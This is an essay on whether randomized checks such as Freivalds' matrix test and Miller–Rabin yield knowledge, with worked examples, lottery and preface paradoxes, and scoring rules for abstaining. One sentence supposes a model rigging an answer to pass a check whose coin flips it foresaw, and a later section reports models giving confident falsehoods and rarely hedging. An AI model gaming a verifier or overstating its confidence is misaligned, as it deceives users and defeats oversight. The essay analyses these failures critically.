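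The same holds for a system that submits its answers to a proof checker. No theorem in this area prevents it from proving that 23 × 17 = 391, from confirming that the proof is valid, or from doing the same for any other theorem it can prove. Löb's theorem even allows it to prove Prov(*p*) → *p* for each of these, since this follows at once from *p*. But if the system is consistent and its logic includes enough arithmetic, it cannot prove that every sentence it could ever prove is true. A user can still rely on one answer without that general proof if the checker is sound, the computer works and the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

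## When a check gives only a probability

A sound proof checker never accepts a false statement. Some quicker checks occasionally accept a wrong answer, but their random choices let the user calculate how rarely this will happen. Epistemologists have long disagreed about whether high probability is enough for knowledge, so it is open to dispute whether the user knows that an answer is right once it passes, even if the chance of accepting a wrong one is less than one in a trillion.

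### A random check with a known error rate

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. In the table below, the top-left entry of the true product is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. A user has asked a model to multiply *A* by *B*, and the model's answer, *C*, has the two columns in the wrong order.

| | *A* | *B* | True product | Model's answer, *C* |
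|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 3 | 1, −6 | 5, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Bottom row | 3, 4 | 1, 6 | 7, 6 | 6, 7 |

*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) uses these matrices to show the weakness of an older check, which compares row and column sums. The wrong answer passes because its rows still add up to 11 and 13 and its columns to 12 and 12. Casting out nines misses swapped digits for a similar reason.

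In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a random check:

1. Flip a coin for each column of *C*, and write the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept *C* if steps 2 and 3 give the same numbers. Otherwise, reject it.

A correct product always passes, because *A*(*Br*) is the same as (*AB*)*r*. For the wrong answer above, there are four possible lists:

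| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Accept |
| 1, 0 | 5, 7 | 6, 6 | Reject |
| 0, 1 | 6, 6 | 5, 7 | Reject |
| 1, 1 | 11, 13 | 11, 13 | Accept |

One round therefore misses this mistake half the time, and no wrong product of any size is more likely to pass. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. If *C* is wrong, the difference *AB* − *C* has an entry *d* that is not zero. Suppose the coin for *d*'s column is flipped last. In *d*'s row, the results of steps 2 and 3 will then differ by some number *s* if the last flip gives 0, and by *s* + *d* if it gives 1. These cannot both be zero, so at least one outcome of the last flip exposes the error.

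If each round uses new coin flips, a wrong product passes *k* rounds with probability at most (1/2)*ᵏ*. For 40 rounds, that is less than one in a trillion. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 40 rounds of the test take about 120 million multiplications, while computing the product by the school method takes a billion.

This bound holds for every wrong product, whatever caused the mistake, because the randomness comes from the test. If a model had access to the coin flips in advance, it could construct a wrong answer that passes.

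As with any false-accept rate, the chance that an accepted product is wrong also depends on the odds beforehand. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, derives this limit for a similar test:

P(wrong | passes) ≤ (1/2)*ᵏ* × P(wrong) / P(right).

If 80% of the model's products are right before checking, an accepted product has at most about a one in four trillion chance of being wrong. If only one in a million is right before checking, that limit rises to about one in a million.

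Large language models run on matrix multiplication, so someone who pays another company to run a model could use such a test to check the company's work. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a way to verify such computations, describes a version that picks the entries of *r* from a larger set of numbers, called a finite field. A single round then passes a wrong product with probability at most one divided by the size of the field. Passing the test would help show that the company had run the model faithfully, but a faithfully run model can still give a wrong answer, such as 381 for 23 × 17.

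Ji and colleagues go further by picking the entries of *r* from a bell curve. If the arithmetic is exact, a wrong product then passes with probability zero, although rounding on a real computer leaves a small chance of error. Even a probability of zero would not satisfy an infallibilist, because it does not make an error impossible. The model's answer above would pass if the two random numbers happened to be equal.

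### The lottery problem

Suppose you hold one ticket in a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner. The organisers have drawn the winning number but have not announced it. If you believe that your ticket has lost, your chance of being wrong is about the same as a wrong product's chance of passing 40 rounds. Yet most people would not say that you know your ticket has lost.

In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami points to two signs that you don't know a lottery ticket has lost when you have only the odds to go on. You would be reluctant to say outright that it has lost, and you would keep it until the result was announced. He knows of only two epistemologists, Morillo and Reed, who accept that odds alone can give this kind of knowledge.

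The problem arises even when there may be no winner. Keith DeRose imagined a billionaire who gives numbered tickets to a million people and then draws one of 100 million numbers. There is a 99% chance that nobody has won, but a ticket holder still doesn't seem to know that she has lost.

The safety condition, that a belief could not easily have been false, offers one explanation. Your ticket could easily have won, and you would still have believed that it had lost. It is less clear what safety implies about the matrix test. If the model could easily have swapped two columns, it did so in some close worlds, and in a few of those all 40 lists miss the mistake. Any particular series of coin flips could have occurred as easily as any other, so a strict version of safety seems to rule out knowledge however many rounds the test runs. If the model could not easily have made a mistake, its belief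 may be safe, but not because of the test.

In Martin Smith's explanation, evidence gives a claim "normic support" if it would be abnormal for the claim to be false despite the evidence, meaning that this would need a special explanation. If a proof checker accepts a false equation, there must be a bug or some other fault, but your lottery ticket could win without anything having gone wrong. Smith holds that justified belief requires normic support, so you are not even justified in believing that your ticket has lost, only that it very probably has.

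By this standard, the matrix test looks like the lottery, because a wrong product can pass all 40 rounds through bad luck alone. If the model usually multiplies matrices correctly, its mistake might itself need explaining. But then the normic support would come from the model's competence and the test would add none, which is hard to accept when the test is so good at catching mistakes.

Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow connect knowledge more closely to probability. Roughly, they think people can know that a possibility is false if it is sufficiently less normal than what is actually the case, and they measure normality by how probable the answers to some question are. All the answers to "Which ticket won?" are equally probable, so nobody can rule out any ticket. But if someone is about to flip a fair coin until it lands heads, "more than 40" is a far less probable answer to "How many flips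 will it take?" than "one" or "two", so people may be able to know that it will take at most 40. The chance of being wrong is (1/2)⁴⁰, the same as the upper bound on the chance of error for 40 rounds of Freivalds' test.

On this view, a system could know that its product is right after 40 rounds, because by then "wrong" is an extremely improbable answer to "Is the product right?" But "yes" is an equally improbable answer to "Did my ticket win?", so by the same reasoning the ticket holder seems to know that her ticket lost when she asks that question. Anyone who thinks that the system knows but the ticket holder doesn't has to explain why her question is the wrong one to use.

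### Probabilistic proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians use random tests but do not publish them as proofs. The best-known example is the Miller–Rabin test, which looks for "witnesses" that a number is not prime. To test 391, a program picks a number from 1 to 390, raises it to the power 195, and finds the remainder on division by 391. If 391 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 390. For 2, the remainder is 348, so 2 is a witness. This proves that 391 is not prime without finding its factors.

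For 391, every number from 2 to 389 is a witness. Michael Rabin proved that for any odd number that is not prime, at least three-quarters of the possible picks are witnesses. Such a number therefore passes the test on *k* random picks with probability at most (1/4)ᵏ, so 20 picks give the same error limit as 40 rounds of Freivalds' test.

In 1997, the philosopher Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject such evidence. They already accept proofs that skip steps, proofs so long and complicated that mistakes are likely, and proofs that rely on computers. In a mailing-list message titled *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to say that results confirmed by random tests should appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

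Hardware error rates give his argument some support. Ji and colleagues cite a field study of Google's servers that found an average of up to five single-bit errors an hour in eight gigabytes of memory. Servers can correct many such errors, but a long deductive calculation may still be more likely to go wrong than 20 random picks are to miss a witness.

Easwaran defends the mathematicians by appealing to transferability. He calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. Suppose the model that swapped two columns reports that its product passed with the list "1, 1" forty times. A reader can confirm every calculation, but the passes are good evidence only if the lists came from coin flips, and the report cannot show that they did. In a deductive proof, it doesn't matter how the author found the steps.

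Jackson (2009) replies in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that Easwaran's definition of transferability is unsuitable, and that random arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. Fallis grants in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that he had considered only the goals of individual mathematicians, but he denies that transferability explains why mathematicians reject random tests completely.

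Easwaran regards transferability as a virtue for a community, which a mathematician working alone would not need. So a test's lack of transferability gives no reason to deny that a system knows the result if it ran the test and has good grounds to think its lists were random. A user who has only the system's report is in a weaker position, though she can run the test again with her own coin flips.

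Hamami's objection would apply to the system as well. He argues that anyone who can know that a number is prime from a random test can also know lottery propositions:

1. Suppose you know that a number is prime because 20 random picks found no witness.
2. You also know that a prime number has no witnesses.
3. So you can deduce, and thereby know, that any other number you might pick is not a witness.

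Hamami compares this to drawing balls from an urn. You know that either all the balls are white or more than three-quarters are black. You draw 20 balls, putting each one back, and all are white. He doubts that you know the next ball will not be black. If you don't, by the same reasoning you don't know that the number is prime.

Easwaran had already distinguished random tests from lotteries. If the number had not been prime, the test would almost certainly have found a witness, whereas the odds on a lottery ticket are the same whether it wins or loses. Hamami replies that this difference doesn't help with the deduced beliefs, because in the unlikely case that the next pick is a witness, you would still have believed beforehand that it was not.

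That reply assumes that the number has already passed the test. If we instead start before the test and suppose that the next pick is a witness, then the number is not prime, and 20 random picks would very probably have shown this. Your belief about the next pick is therefore much better connected to the facts than a belief about a lottery ticket, so calling it knowledge seems less odd.

### A thousand answers that are probably right

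A second problem is that small chances of error add up when a system combines its answers. If a system gives 1,000 answers and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. On average, ten would be wrong. Multiplying the probabilities is correct here, unlike in Hume's regress, because the claim that all 1,000 answers are right is false if even one is wrong.

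In 1965, David Makinson described a similar puzzle, now called the preface paradox. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. But she knows that long books nearly always contain errors, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Each of her beliefs seems reasonable, though they cannot all be true.

If ten of the system's answers are wrong, it knows at most the other 990, so it doesn't know that all 1,000 are right. The case where it makes no mistakes is harder. If a 99% chance of being right can be enough for knowledge, the system might then know every answer. By combining the answers one at a time, it could apparently come to know by deduction that all 1,000 are right, even though the chance of this was only about 0.004% beforehand.

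Requiring a higher probability for knowledge only means that it takes more answers for the puzzle to arise. If each answer has a 99.999% chance of being right, 1,000 answers have a 99% chance of all being right, but a million answers have less than a 0.005% chance.

Another response is to deny that people can always extend their knowledge by combining things they know. The system would then know that each answer is correct but not that they all are. The drawback is that much reasoning combines premises. For example, an engineer who knows that each of 50 components works could not always conclude that they all do.

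Williamson keeps the principle and would accept that a system that knows each answer can know that they are all right. The whole list would then be part of the system's evidence and have a probability of 100%, whatever the chance beforehand that every answer was right. But the system's records could be the same in the far more common cases where a few answers are wrong, so a user would be unwise to rely on the whole list.

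How quickly doubt accumulates also depends on what causes the mistakes. If they all come from one fault, which has a 1% chance of occurring and would make every answer wrong, the whole list still has a 99% chance of being right. The user is then much more likely to get a perfect list, but also has a 1% chance of getting one with no correct answers.

### Knowing that an answer is probably right

Someone who does not know that her lottery ticket has lost still seems to know that it has *probably* lost. Similarly, a system that cannot know its answer is right may know that the answer is probably right. This can be ordinary knowledge about a frequency, such as knowing that 95% of the answers the system accepts are right.

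Sarah Moss has defended the bolder idea that a degree of confidence can itself be knowledge. On her view, a system's 95% confidence in an answer can be knowledge even if the system has no belief about how often such answers are correct. It can also fail to be knowledge for the same reasons an ordinary belief can. Suppose a model adopts 95% confidence after reading an evaluation report that gives its accuracy as 95%, but the report is about a different model that happens to have the same accuracy. The model's confidence is reasonable, but it matches the model's real accuracy only by luck, as when a man reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

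A product is either right or wrong, so it is not obvious what it would mean for 95% confidence in it to be correct. Moss treats probabilities as part of what a person believes, so a person can know that "it is probably right" without this really being a claim about statistics. A user who finds this obscure can settle for knowing frequencies, but then she has to decide which group of answers to count, which is the generality problem again.

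On either view, if one should assert only what one knows, a system that knows only that its answer is probably right should say "probably". Language models often don't. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models in its experiments hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Users could infer little from a confident tone, because 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong, compared with 64.0% of the hedged ones. When a question left out what it was about, only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption before answering.

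### When to answer and when to abstain

A system can also use a probability to decide whether to answer, without settling whether it knows the answer. Suppose it gains 1 point for a right answer, loses *L* points for a wrong one and scores 0 if it abstains. If its probability of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*. So the system should answer if

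*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Loss for a wrong answer | Answer if the probability of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

If 95% of the answers a system accepts are right, it should give them when a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but withhold them when a mistake does 99 times as much harm, as a wrong drug dose might.

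The top row of the table describes most tests of language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring is one reason why models state falsehoods confidently. If a test penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They also asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

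Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions, and both know 600 of the answers. The first abstains on the remaining 400, while the second guesses and gets 100 of them right. Ordinary marking gives the guesser 700 points and the abstainer 600. Subtracting a point for each of the guesser's 300 wrong answers lowers its score to 400.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that each question should state a threshold *t*, such as 90%, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. The model would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which is the same rule solved for *L*. (They give the penalty for a threshold of 75% as 2 points, but their formula makes it 3.) They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does in real use. That harm varies too much between users for this to be practical, so they settle for thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but visible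 to everyone.

Changing how answers are marked would not remove the source of the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model cannot avoid mistakes about facts it cannot tell from falsehoods. They imagine taking equal numbers of true statements and plausible errors, and classifying each statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the possible errors greatly outnumber the truths and the model is well calibrated in a fairly weak sense, the rate at which it generates errors will be at least about twice the error rate of this classification. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

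But this doesn't make confident falsehoods inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer from a fixed list of questions and answers, use a calculator for arithmetic, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood.

### A calculated limit and a stated confidence

The rule for abstaining depends on an accurate probability. A model might report 97% confidence in every answer but be right only 60% of the time. If it loses 9 points for each mistake, following the rule means answering every question and losing an average of 3 points per question, which is worse than always abstaining.

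The limit on the error probability of Freivalds' test comes from a proof, so it applies to any wrong product, even one unlike anything the model has produced before. A measured false-accept rate comes from a sample of answers, so it is a good guide only to similar answers. A confidence percentage in a model's output may not be based on a proof or a measurement, and such percentages have often been too high when checked against actual accuracy.

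Easwaran makes a similar distinction within mathematics. Most mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, partly because nobody has found a counterexample among the first several million numbers. This is evidence, but nobody can say how likely that result would be if the conjecture were false. With a random test, the user can calculate an upper limit on the probability that a false claim would pass.

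Even a calculated limit depends on the trusted base. The user must have given the program the right matrices in the right order, since *AB* and *BA* are usually different. The lists must also be random, but computers normally produce them with a formula whose output only looks random, a worry Fallis mentions about Rabin's test. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the formula is broken and produces "1, 1" every time, so that the swapped columns always pass. After 20 rounds, the risk from unlucky coin flips is also about one in a million. More rounds reduce only the risk from coin flips, so a user who wants to lower the rest has to check the random number generator.
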